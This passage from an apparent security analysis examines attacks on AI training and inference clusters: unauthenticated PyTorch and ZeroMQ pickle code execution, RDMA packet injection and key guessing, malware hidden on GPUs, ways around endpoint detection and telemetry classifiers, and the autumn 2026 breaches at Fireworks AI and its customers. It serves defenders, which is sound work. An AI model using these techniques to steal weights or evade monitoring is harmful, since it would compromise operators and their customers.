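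XGBoost, a library for training decision trees, also connects its workers without authentication, and its *Security disclosure* advises users to train on a secured network.

### What another machine could do

Stopping the job is the easiest attack. An attacker who can write to the store can change the workers' entries or take a worker's place before it joins. Large jobs usually stop when one worker fails, and they lose all progress since the last checkpoint. The 504-GPU cluster that saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours could lose up to about 1,100 GPU-hours this way.

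Reading the traffic is harder, because a modern network switch sends each machine only the data addressed to it. The attacker has to control a switch, tap a cable or trick the machines into sending their traffic through his own. The gradients alone wouldn't give him the model, but PyTorch's data-parallel mode normally begins by copying the first worker's weights to all the others, so someone listening at the start of a job could collect all the weights. Checkpoints often cross the same network. Inavolu and Hasan point out in their talk *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (2026) that the KV cache, the intermediate results an inference server keeps for each conversation, does too.

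An attacker in that position could also change the gradients. The ring method gives every GPU the same totals, so the change would reach all of them, and comparing the workers' copies of the weights wouldn't reveal it. A large change would show up as a jump in the training error, but a small one might look like ordinary noise.

Workers risk remote code execution when they send each other Python objects, such as settings or lists of files, because PyTorch packs these with pickle. PyTorch's remote-call feature also creates this risk, since it lets one worker run a function on another. Plain gradients can't carry code because they are only numbers.

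### CVE-2024-5480 and the remote-call feature

In 2024 a report on that feature was assigned CVE-2024-5480. The receiving worker didn't check which function the caller had named, so a caller could run commands by naming one of Python's built-in functions, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. The report described an attack on the master node of a training job.

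The CVE Program later rejected the number, probably because PyTorch's policy does not count any of the topics under its heading on using PyTorch securely as vulnerabilities of PyTorch. A similar report, CVE-2024-48063, is still in the database, but OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) records that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended. GitHub withdrew a third report, which it had rated 9.8 out of 10, because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch" (Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory*).

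These decisions leave operators with confusing scan results. *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a scanner that still flagged the library after a user upgraded from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1. No version had a fix, because the developers never regarded the behaviour as a bug. Debian still lists PyTorch as vulnerable to CVE-2024-48063 in every Debian release, despite calling the CVE a non-issue.

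Most large training jobs don't use the remote-call feature, but they do use the store and the other distributed features. An operator who takes "rejected" to mean "safe" may leave those open to a whole office network.

### ShadowMQ

Inference servers need the same kind of internal traffic when they split a large model across several GPUs. Several development teams used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. If the connection doesn't require authentication, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs code on the server when it is unpickled.

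Oligo's Avi Lumelsky found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly the same code in several other servers. In *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), he attributes the spread to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both.

| Software | CVE number | State of the fix in November 2025 |
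|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | The server checks a code made with a secret key before it accepts a message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | The msgpack format replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | None |

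Switching to JSON or msgpack is the stronger fix because, like safetensors, these formats hold only data. NVIDIA's check blocks senders who lack the secret key, but someone who steals the key can still send a malicious pickle. Operators who stayed on vLLM's older engine still had the flaw.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta, but Lumelsky's evidence for that is weak. He shows that SGLang copied code from vLLM and that Max copied from both, but Llama Stack is only where he first noticed the pattern. The developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently, and a search for copied files wouldn't find every case.

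Lumelsky also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which he says clearly belonged to production inference servers. He searched for ZeroMQ's standard greeting, which is the same in every program that uses the library, including many outside AI. The count therefore doesn't measure how many servers unpickle what they receive. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max, and reported no attacks by others.

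CVE-2025-32444 is a separate case of the same mistake in vLLM. Some operators use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write the answers, and Mooncake is a system for moving the KV cache between them. vLLM's Mooncake integration unpickled messages from unauthenticated ZeroMQ connections and listened for them on all of a machine's network addresses. MITRE's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) lists versions from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5 as affected, and only on servers that use Mooncake. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. CISA knew of no exploitation when the record came out, but judged that attackers could automate it.

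This vLLM flaw gives an intruder much the same as PyTorch's remote calls do. The vLLM flaw scored 10 for severity, while the CVE number for PyTorch's was withdrawn, because only vLLM's maintainers treated the problem as a bug. Updating vLLM doesn't close the PyTorch connections it still uses between nodes. By default, vLLM uses the local machine's own address for its data-parallel coordinator and for KV-cache transfers. An operator who spreads the server over several nodes has to replace that address, and should choose one on a private network.

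### How RDMA works

Most large clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) for the heaviest traffic between nodes. RDMA lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers, supports RDMA, and a variant called RoCE provides it over Ethernet.

A program first registers a block of memory with its card, which issues a 32-bit key for it. The program then exchanges keys, memory addresses and connection numbers with its partner, normally over an ordinary network connection. After that, the receiving card decides by itself whether to accept each packet. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, describe the checks:

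1. The card looks for an open connection that matches the sender's network address and the 24-bit connection number in the packet.
2. It compares the packet's 24-bit sequence number with the one it expects next.
3. For a direct read or write, it checks that the connection may use the memory under the key provided.

The card makes no further check on who is asking. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key and address could let one customer read or corrupt another's data quickly and without detection. At 400 gigabits per second, the rate of a single card in the K2-Horizon nodes, copying the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model to another node would take about three seconds. The thief would still have to get the weights out of the cluster.

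Operators can also divide an InfiniBand network into partitions. A program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of partition keys, and the port discards packets whose key isn't on its list. Every packet carries its partition key unencrypted, so the key identifies a partition but isn't secret. Partitioning therefore protects the network only as long as an intruder can't change the lists.

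### Guessing the numbers

The checks depend on numbers that are easy to guess, as Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed in *ReDMArk*. They impersonated one end of a connection and injected packets into it, reached memory without permission and disrupted service. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that both the connection numbers and the memory keys were predictable.

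The later NeVerMore study tested 31 network cards of five models from Mellanox and Broadcom. All five models assigned connection numbers in order, starting near the same low value after each restart, so an attacker could predict them and had only the sequence number left to guess. The researchers tried all of its roughly 16.8 million possible values in 1.6 seconds. Sending the full set also returned the victim's counter to its starting value, so the genuine connection continued normally.

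In one attack, the attacker had an ordinary account on a machine that shared its network card with the victim. The cards let the attacker open a second connection to the victim's destination, and because RDMA packets don't include the sender's connection number, the receiver couldn't tell the two connections apart. This worked even when IPsec, a standard for encrypting network traffic, protected the link, because IPsec secured the path between the two machines and both users were entitled to use it.

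An attacker on another machine needs administrator rights there to take on the victim's network address. IPsec stops this version of the attack. Taranov and colleagues changed an address on InfiniBand, where people generally believed that only the subnet manager, which assigns addresses, could do so. The manager corrected the address within seconds, but that was long enough to start the attack.

The main target in the study was storage. Many clusters attach remote disks through NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that often runs on RDMA. An unprivileged user could bypass file permissions and manipulate data on such a disk directly, so Linux permissions alone aren't enough to protect checkpoints stored there.

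Other attacks only slow or break connections. Switches mark packets when the network is congested, and the receiving card then returns a notice that makes the sender slow down. A privileged attacker who knew the connection number could forge these notices. In one test, forged notices cut a connection's throughput from 2,713 MB per second to 0.04 MB per second. Gradient exchange proceeds at the pace of the slowest worker, so slowing one connection could slow the whole job.

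An ordinary user could also forge disconnect requests. The secret keys meant to prevent this came from one random number combined with a simple counter, and the researchers' tool found them within an hour. NCCL normally sets up RDMA connections without the flawed software, so gradient traffic is probably safe, but remote disks are vulnerable.

More recent work concerns customers who share a network card through containers. In *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), one container overloaded the internal resources of an NVIDIA BlueField-3 card and cut another's bandwidth by up to 93.9%. *MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many connections and memory blocks each customer may create. In its tests, this reduced the damage done by a similar attack from 94.5% to 0.08%.

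All of these are laboratory attacks, and no public report describes an intruder using RDMA this way. Most of them need an account on the victim's node or administrator rights on another node. Someone with administrator rights on a Slurm node can already copy the shared key and submit jobs as anyone, which is much less work than attacking RDMA.

### What encryption costs

Operators leave this traffic unprotected mainly for speed, though measurements of the slowdown from protecting it vary widely. Lee and colleagues tested NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts whatever leaves a GPU. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. The GPUs passed data around a ring, and each hop required encrypting and checking a message. PyTorch was sending many small messages. With larger ones, GPT-2-XL was still about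 three times slower than without encryption.

Newer hardware slows down far less with confidential computing turned on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. With eight B200 GPUs, training slowed by 10% to 13%. Inference slowed by about 1% to 3% when the software was well configured and by 30% to 40% when it was badly configured. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but the paired design is sound. They put the loss in NCCL exchanges at about 10%, although their all-reduce speeds, 156 GB per second with protection and 185 without, imply a loss of nearly 16%.

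A tenth of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would be nearly $8 million. Spending it would protect the company mainly against whoever runs the machines, which matters more on rented hardware than in the company's own building.

Both studies looked at GPUs within a single machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure RDMA between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect. Some network cards can encrypt this traffic in hardware. According to NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload*, the ConnectX-6 Dx and ConnectX-7 support this but the plain ConnectX-6 doesn't, so the operator of an older cluster may have to replace every card. NVIDIA also warns that the ConnectX-6 Dx and BlueField-2 may hit a bandwidth limit at 100 gigabits per second or more.

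RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system, so the system's firewall and encryption don't apply to it. Filtering and encrypting the traffic in ordinary software is impractical because doing so would sacrifice much of the speed that operators bought RDMA for.

### Separating jobs and protecting the links

The measure with the least overhead is to give each job, or at least each team, its own network. InfiniBand partitions and their Ethernet equivalent, virtual networks, cause almost no slowdown. The store and the workers' other ports also need rules that admit only the job's own nodes. Standard Kubernetes network policies can enforce these rules for the store, but they usually don't cover RDMA.

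Giving each job whole nodes prevents an attacker from having an account on the victim's node. Where jobs must share a node, an operator can use SR-IOV, which splits one network card into several virtual ones. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes two ways to give Kubernetes pods access to InfiniBand, SR-IOV and a single shared device. NeVerMore's local attacks assume that users are not separated by SR-IOV. According to MTRDMA, SR-IOV doesn't stop one customer from slowing another down, so a shared card also needs limits like those MTRDMA enforces.

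Chen and colleagues put the access rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Their system can let a partner machine read a block of memory but not write to it, whereas an ordinary firewall can only allow or block a connection between two machines. The system kept up with a 200-gigabit network and added less than five microseconds of delay. It doesn't encrypt anything, and it relies on the DPUs and switches not being compromised.

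Control traffic, meaning the store and the exchange of addresses and keys, is small enough to encrypt with little overhead, usually through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Gloo offers this as an option, but PyTorch's store does not, so an operator has to run it through an encrypted tunnel between the nodes. These measures hide the memory keys from anyone listening during connection setup and keep strangers from writing to the store. The gradients and the keys inside later RDMA packets still travel unencrypted.

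Protecting RDMA traffic takes hardware encryption. MACsec encrypts each link between a network card and a switch, below the level of RDMA, and on suitable hardware the host's processor does none of the encryption. Inavolu and Hasan propose letting a Kubernetes job request a node with this protection. Their prototype uses a software version of RDMA, and they claim full speed in their slides without giving measurements. MACsec protects one link at a time, so a compromised switch that holds the keys can still read the data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends IPsec for traffic between clusters or data centres, where data crosses networks that the operator doesn't control.

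Encryption doesn't help against an intruder who already runs code as one of the workers, because that worker holds the job's keys. The other workers will accept his gradients as genuine, and if they also unpickle his messages, he can run code on all of them. Message formats that hold only data would limit him to sending false values, so replacing pickle is worthwhile even on a fully encrypted network.

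## What logging and endpoint detection see on a GPU node

Once an intruder runs code as one of a job's workers, the defender has to notice what that code does. On ordinary company servers, defenders use endpoint detection, in which an agent on each machine records processes, files and connections and raises alerts. On a GPU node, the agent records what a job does on the host but little of what it does on the GPU or over RDMA. Other logs can cover part of the rest if they are enabled.

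### Seven sources

| Source | What it records | Who usually collects it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | New processes, opened files, network connections | Security team | Depends on the contract or storage budget |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the API server and who made them | Platform team or cloud provider | The operator decides; Google keeps records of changes for 400 days |
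| Slurm accounting | User, job name, nodes, times, resources | Cluster administrators | Indefinitely, unless the site sets a limit |
| Ray job history | Submitted commands, their status and output | Often nobody; it stays on the head node | Normally until the cluster shuts down |
| Cloud storage log | Each read and write, with the account and address behind it | Whoever runs the cloud account | The account's owner decides |
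| Network flow log | Addresses, ports, times, bytes sent | Network team | The network's owner decides |
| GPU telemetry | Utilization, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds | Cluster operations team | 15 days by default in Prometheus, a common monitoring database |

Many Linux agents now use eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel after a safety check. These programs can report events such as a new process. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared ways of collecting such events, and only eBPF fully met the study's requirements for efficiency, visibility and safety. The security team normally receives the data. For example, the agent on Texas A&M's machines reports to the university's security operations team, according to its *Endpoint Detection and Response* page.

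An endpoint detection agent had a good chance of catching the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers, who gave some of their malware the name of a kernel worker thread. Real kernel threads have no program file on disk, so an agent that records file paths can expose the disguise. One of the attackers' programs made its system calls directly instead of through the standard C library. Lumelsky and Elbaz say this technique gets past many security products, and an agent has to monitor the kernel to catch those calls.

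Kubernetes writes nothing to its audit log until an administrator gives it a policy, and Amazon's hosted version doesn't pass the log to customers unless they enable it. With the log on, an administrator could have seen the ARTEX attacker create a privileged pod. But Ray jobs go to Ray's own interface, not the Kubernetes API server, so the audit log wouldn't have recorded the jobs the ShadowRay attackers submitted.

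Slurm's accounting database links each job to a user and a list of nodes. The user chooses the job's name, and the database stores the job's script only if the site turns that on. If an intruder uses the MUNGE key to forge another user's credential, Slurm records the job under that user.

Ray's job history contains the commands, and Lumelsky and Elbaz could read the attackers' reverse-shell code there. However, anyone who can submit jobs can also delete the records of finished jobs.

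Amazon, Google and Microsoft all leave download logging for their object stores off by default. Amazon keeps a free 90-day history, but only of administrative actions such as creating a bucket. A thief who downloads a checkpoint with a stolen key may therefore leave no record that the checkpoint's owner can read.

A flow log would show that a machine sent 140 GB to an unfamiliar address, even if the thief encrypted the data. Mining is harder to spot in flow logs because it needs little bandwidth, and the ShadowRay 2.0 miners used encrypted connections on port 443, the usual port for websites. Amazon's flow logs omit requests to the metadata service, so they don't record the theft of temporary keys from it.

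Retention matters because intrusions can last a long time. ShadowRay 2.0 may have run for fourteen months before Oligo reported it. An operator who kept only 15 days of GPU readings couldn't have found out when the mining began.

### Activity an agent can't see

When a program starts a computation on a GPU, the host's kernel receives a single request to the GPU driver. Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* explains that the billions of instructions that follow cause no further system calls for an eBPF program to record. GPUs also copy data to and from main memory, and to one another, without involving the CPU.

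NVIDIA has published the source of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, so Edera, which sells isolation software, overstates one part of the problem when it describes NVIDIA's driver as closed. An agent can also record the calls that programs make to CUDA, NVIDIA's library for running code on GPUs. Those calls show that a program launched a computation or copied a block of memory, but not what the computation was for.

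An intruder could use this blind spot to hide malware. Slides from a 2026 SoCal Linux Expo talk describe sending an encrypted program to the GPU, decrypting it there and returning it to main memory. The program still has to make system calls to steal a key or open a connection, and the agent can see those calls. The blind spot is more serious for misuse that runs almost entirely on the GPU, such as mining cryptocurrency or running someone else's model.

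GPU memory is difficult to examine even after an alert. Endpoint agents scan main memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to obstruct digital investigations, lists the GPU among targets that researchers have largely neglected. Clearing GPU memory between users destroys evidence, so investigators have to copy the memory while the suspicious job is still running.

An agent also misses RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system. On newer systems the GPU itself can issue the network requests. *SigmaTrace* (2026) reports that one GPU computation may issue hundreds of them, while a standard profiling tool shows only totals for the network card. An intruder could therefore copy weights from one node's memory to another's and leave little more than a rise in the byte count.

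Switches give an independent view of this traffic. An Ethernet switch can sample RoCE packets because they look like ordinary internet traffic to it, and InfiniBand ports count the bytes they carry. Neither the samples nor the counts show what the data was. But a thief usually has to take the weights out of the cluster over an ordinary connection that a flow log covers.

Some clusters rent machines for only a few hours when demand rises, and lose any logs left on their disks when the machines are returned. Installing the agent in the node's disk image, so that it forwards records as soon as the node starts, avoids most of the loss. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), the draft guide for supercomputers, warns that diskless nodes have nowhere to keep their logs if the central logging service fails.

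A malicious job can also look like ordinary work. A Python program that reads a checkpoint and uploads it to a cloud bucket makes much the same system calls whether it is stealing the weights or running the team's nightly backup. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to know who started the program, which files it read and where it sent them. That requires combining the scheduler's record with the storage and network logs, which usually belong to different teams.

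### 23.9 GB in use at 0%

On a compromised cluster with NVIDIA A100 cards, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 GB of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilization. They inferred that a hidden miner was running, but they gave no power reading, and the two numbers alone don't prove it.

NVIDIA's utilization figure is the share of recent time during which the GPU was running any computation. Memory can stay full while utilization is zero, as happens when an inference server is waiting for a request or someone has left a notebook open.

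Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the 0% to the miner running as a subprocess. That could explain a 0% reading for one of Ray's own workers, but not for the whole card, because Ray gets the whole-card figure from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which counts every program. Most other monitoring tools also read NVML, so they might have shown the same 0%.

Power draw is the reading most likely to have contradicted the 0% utilization figure, because a miner can't earn anything without computing, which uses power. An A100's power limit is 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version. A reading near that limit would have been strong evidence that the utilization figure was wrong. A reading near idle would have suggested that the program holding the memory wasn't mining at that moment.

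*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports a similar comparison on an NVIDIA L40S, which has a 350-watt limit. An imitation miner showed 0% utilization throughout a five-minute run, yet the card drew 87.2 watts, against 44.6 when idle, and kept its processor clock near 2,400 MHz. A simulated inference job also showed 0% utilization, drew less than 90 watts and ran at 2,520 MHz, which contradicts the paper's claim that this combination is uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload. A card often raises its clocks and power when a program only holds it open, so 87 watts is weak evidence of mining.

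The process list is a good second check. NVML shows which processes hold memory on each card, and an administrator can look up the owner of the 23.9 GB in the host's process table. The owner might be a Ray worker or a program posing as a DNS filter, one of the disguises used in this campaign. Ray's record of GPU reservations would also have shown whether any job was supposed to be using the card.

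An intruder with root could falsify all of these readings, because software on the node collects them. Readings from power meters outside the host's operating system are harder to falsify but less precise. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of attacks that manipulate GPUs' power use, found that a pattern visible at the GPU became smoother at the server level, and it lists rack meters as updating about once a second. An eight-GPU server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so an extra 43 watts would be hard to notice in its total, but a card running at full power on a supposedly idle server would be obvious.

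### What an agent costs

Operators have good reasons to keep endpoint agents off compute nodes. If an agent briefly delayed each of 63 nodes in a random 1% of training steps, about 47% of steps would have at least one late node, and the other workers would usually have to wait for it. Losing 1% of throughput on a 504-GPU cluster is like losing five GPUs.

An agent with its own kernel module has to match the kernel version, as NVIDIA's driver does, so a kernel update may have to wait until both vendors support it. Edera's example of the worst case is July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's agent crashed millions of Windows machines. An agent that uses eBPF is much less likely to cause such a crash, because the kernel checks eBPF programs for safety before loading them. Even a program that only monitors the GPU may hold the card open and block a reset between jobs.

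The published measurements are less alarming than these arguments, but they don't settle the matter:

| Who measured | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | eBPF probes during a processor benchmark on up to eight nodes | Less than 1% lost on one to four nodes; unclear on eight |
| *Attestation is All You Need* | Probes on a supercomputing system for AI agents | 0.33% lost on jobs that mostly compute, 3.87% on jobs that mostly read and write files |
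| *Are we there yet?* | Three open-source collectors on server programs | Significant slowdown from auditd, Linux's older audit system |
| A Red Hat customer | A commercial agent on a host with 100 virtual machines | Load average roughly doubled |

Wilson (2021), in *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, ran the benchmark while a script imitated an intruder. On eight nodes, the probes' effect on performance could have been anywhere from a 1.62% loss to a 1.46% gain, because identical runs without probes also differed. The probes logged all the imitation attacks but were noisy, producing 19,627 records for 1,703 domain lookups. Wilson, who runs a university cluster, thinks an agent that slows jobs by even one or two percent has little chance of adoption.

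*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) shows why the estimates vary. Its probes cut the rate at which programs could open files by 19.4% and read them by 22.1%, but they barely slow a job that rarely uses files. GPU training usually makes little use of files except when it loads data or saves a checkpoint. In *Are we there yet?* (2023), the slowdowns shrank as the number of processor cores rose, which is encouraging for GPU nodes because they usually have many cores.

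Red Hat's *Heavy Load AVG after install EDR CyberReason* describes a customer's complaint. Load average counts processes that are running or waiting, so it doesn't directly measure lost work. None of the four cases involves a commercial agent on a GPU training job. An operator can better measure how much an agent slows training by running the same job several times with the agent and several times without it.

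Operators who monitor their nodes argue that going without monitoring is worse. Cryptominers got into the National Research Platform, a Kubernetes cluster shared by many research institutions, through notebook servers that users had left unsecured. Administrators first relied on alerts for overloaded nodes, but these often pointed to legitimate work (*The National Research Platform*, 2025). They then adopted Falco, an open-source tool that records each process's command, parent process and pod, and found that it helped them identify miners much faster.

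The volume of data can be manageable on a small cluster. In a case study of its own product, the network-equipment maker Cisco reports 130,000 to 160,000 events a day, or fewer than two a second on average, from a cluster with four GPU workers.

An operator who won't accept an agent on the host can instead inspect the host's memory from a BlueField network card, using software described in NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*. NVIDIA says the software doesn't affect performance. It reads only the kernel's data structures, so it can reveal a disguised process but not the contents of GPU memory.

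NIST takes a middle position in its draft, letting operators adjust malware scanning where it hurts performance. It prefers checking running processes to scanning huge file systems. For fast connections, it suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original isn't delayed.

### Recognising workloads from GPU readings

Most recent research on GPU telemetry aims to help regulators or cloud companies check whether a GPU is training a model. The largest such study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), trained a classifier on nine NVML readings taken once a second, including power, memory use and clock speeds. The data came from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in all. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and, in 36 cases, cryptocurrency mining.

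The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. If that false-positive rate held for every 30-second window, a GPU that served customers all day would trigger about 88 false alarms. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but would then miss short jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing a little training into a stream of inference. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, on new disguises designed by people who knew how an earlier version worked, and few intruders would know that much about a company's detector.

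The classifier can detect that a GPU is training a model, but not whether the person training it has permission. Its output becomes useful when compared with the scheduler's record. If Slurm lists a week-long training job on a node but the GPU's activity looks like cryptocurrency mining for hours, someone should look at the node.

The same readings are poor at revealing weight theft. Benda and colleagues simulated it by repeatedly copying 1 GB from the card to main memory. The card drew 33.6 watts, less than when idle, and NVML reported outgoing traffic of about 603 KB per second. At that speed, one copy would take 28 minutes, longer than the five-minute test, so either the counter missed most of the traffic or the copying barely ran. The simulated inference job showed slightly more traffic than the simulated theft. Weights can also be stolen from the checkpoint store without using a GPU.

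Other researchers have tried not to rely on the node's own counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) put a current probe on the power supply of one GPU and recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them from workloads designed to deceive it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses timed cryptographic puzzles to test whether a card is busy, but doesn't measure how often the method is wrong. Both approaches suit an inspector who distrusts the GPU's owner. A company protecting its own cluster would spend far less by collecting the ordinary counter readings and storing them off the node, where an intruder can't rewrite them.

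### Logs worth adding

| Gap | What to add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code running on the GPU | Power, clocks and the process list for each card, compared with the scheduler's reservations | Misuse inside an authorised job |
| GPU memory | Memory use by process; a copy of the memory before the suspicious job ends | The contents, unless the team has tools to read them |
| RDMA traffic | Byte counts from switches; flow logs at the cluster's edge | What the data was |
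| Short-lived nodes | An agent in the disk image that forwards records continuously | The last moments before a crash |
| Malicious jobs that resemble normal ones | Download logs from the checkpoint store, matched to jobs by user and time | Theft by someone who normally reads those files |

An operator who can add only one of these seven sources should probably add the download log on the checkpoint bucket, because none of the others would show a download made from outside with a stolen key.

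## What intruders took from AI infrastructure companies

In October and early November 2026, at least a dozen companies that host software, models or GPU machines for AI developers reported intrusions. Most of the intruders seem to have wanted keys to AI models. The Fireworks AI case is the best documented, and the one in which intruders reportedly accessed model weights.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

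Fireworks runs open models and training jobs for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it found someone using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had read environment variables used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). This affected a limited number of customer accounts.

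Customers had stored API keys and tokens in those variables. Jobs need such keys in readable form, and evidently anyone with the right internal credential could read them too. Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder got that credential. At the time, it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

Its update of November 9 reported much more. By then Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-language summary, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, divides the exposed data into three groups:

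- descriptions of customers' resources, such as names, ID numbers and creation dates
- billing records, including addresses, invoices, balances and use of credits, but no payment card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store
- for a few customers, secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights

The update also described a second intrusion. On October 23, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload. Fireworks said this "led to additional customer data impact" (quoted in Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed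 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

None of these accounts names the cloud provider or explains what the workload did. The workload could evidently reach customer data from machines meant for research, so keeping customer data separate from those machines would have limited the damage. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves for training and batch jobs. The company says it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

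### The unfinished weights

The accounts differ on which intrusion reached the weights. Claims Journal links the weights to the early October intrusion, while 杨 lists them among the losses from both. If Claims Journal is right, the intruder may already have reached the weights when Fireworks said it had no evidence of that.

The company's own phrase was "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 takes "incomplete" to mean that these were checkpoints from unfinished training. It could also mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, which would be much less useful. The "fragments" of datasets also come from the Chinese summary, and the English accounts mention only datasets.

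It is also uncertain whether anyone copied the weights. Fireworks confirmed that the breach "impacted" the weights, which may mean only that the intruder could open the files. Copying is plausible, since an intruder who can read a file can usually save it.

It is also unclear what the weights were worth. Fireworks specialises in open models, so its customers were probably fine-tuning public models on their own data. If the private part was only a 1 GB adapter, copying it would take eight seconds at 1 Gbit/s. Even so, the evidence is stronger than in the ShadowRay campaigns, where no victim reported that intruders had reached its weights.

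### What Fireworks' customers lost

Three customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, though David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three.

On October 7, an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts didn't go off. Uber cut the connection on October 9, after Fireworks told it about the breach.

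Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, lost more because some of the stolen data contained credentials that the company had failed to remove. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that it had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket, which held agent traces (records of what Cursor's AI coding agent did for users), mostly from 2025.

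With those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On October 29 they used one of the newly found credentials to plant altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the exposed traces, and the attack started with those credentials.

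Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had transcripts of customers' chats with its AI assistant stolen from Fireworks. Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that the intruders had accessed only a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that they might also have reached customer data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the theft affected under 1% of workspaces and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks on November 4, but the intruders had already copied the transcripts.

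Fireworks by default doesn't keep the prompts and answers that pass through its inference service, and it has found no evidence that they leaked. Notion's transcripts were in a dataset for classification jobs, which sort chats by topic or purpose, so the policy apparently didn't protect them. A customer therefore has to ask separately what a supplier stores for batch jobs and training.

Uber and Cursor both accepted a supplier's key from any location. Cursor has since limited the locations where its credentials work, when its service providers allow it. That blocks a thief who takes a key elsewhere, but not one who uses it from the supplier's own machines. Sending the supplier less data and deleting it after each job protects against both.

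### Lightning AI, Andromeda and Brev

Wiz's list of the autumn's incidents included nine companies by October 30 and twelve by November 3 (Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*). Besides Fireworks, three of the twelve rent out GPUs or run training: Lightning AI, which develops the PyTorch Lightning training library; Andromeda, which supplies GPU clusters; and Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting GPU machines.

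| Company and date | Reported entry point | What the intruders reached or sought | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, October 6 | Internal credentials | Customers' secrets and billing records; datasets and incomplete models for some | How the intruder got the credentials |
| Fireworks, October 24 | A cloud provider | Development machines and customer files | Which provider; what the workload did |
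| Lightning AI, October 15 | Stolen credentials | Stored environment variables, especially AI keys | Where the credentials came from |
| Andromeda, October 9 | Not given | Stored environment variables, especially AI keys | The entry point; the number of customers affected |
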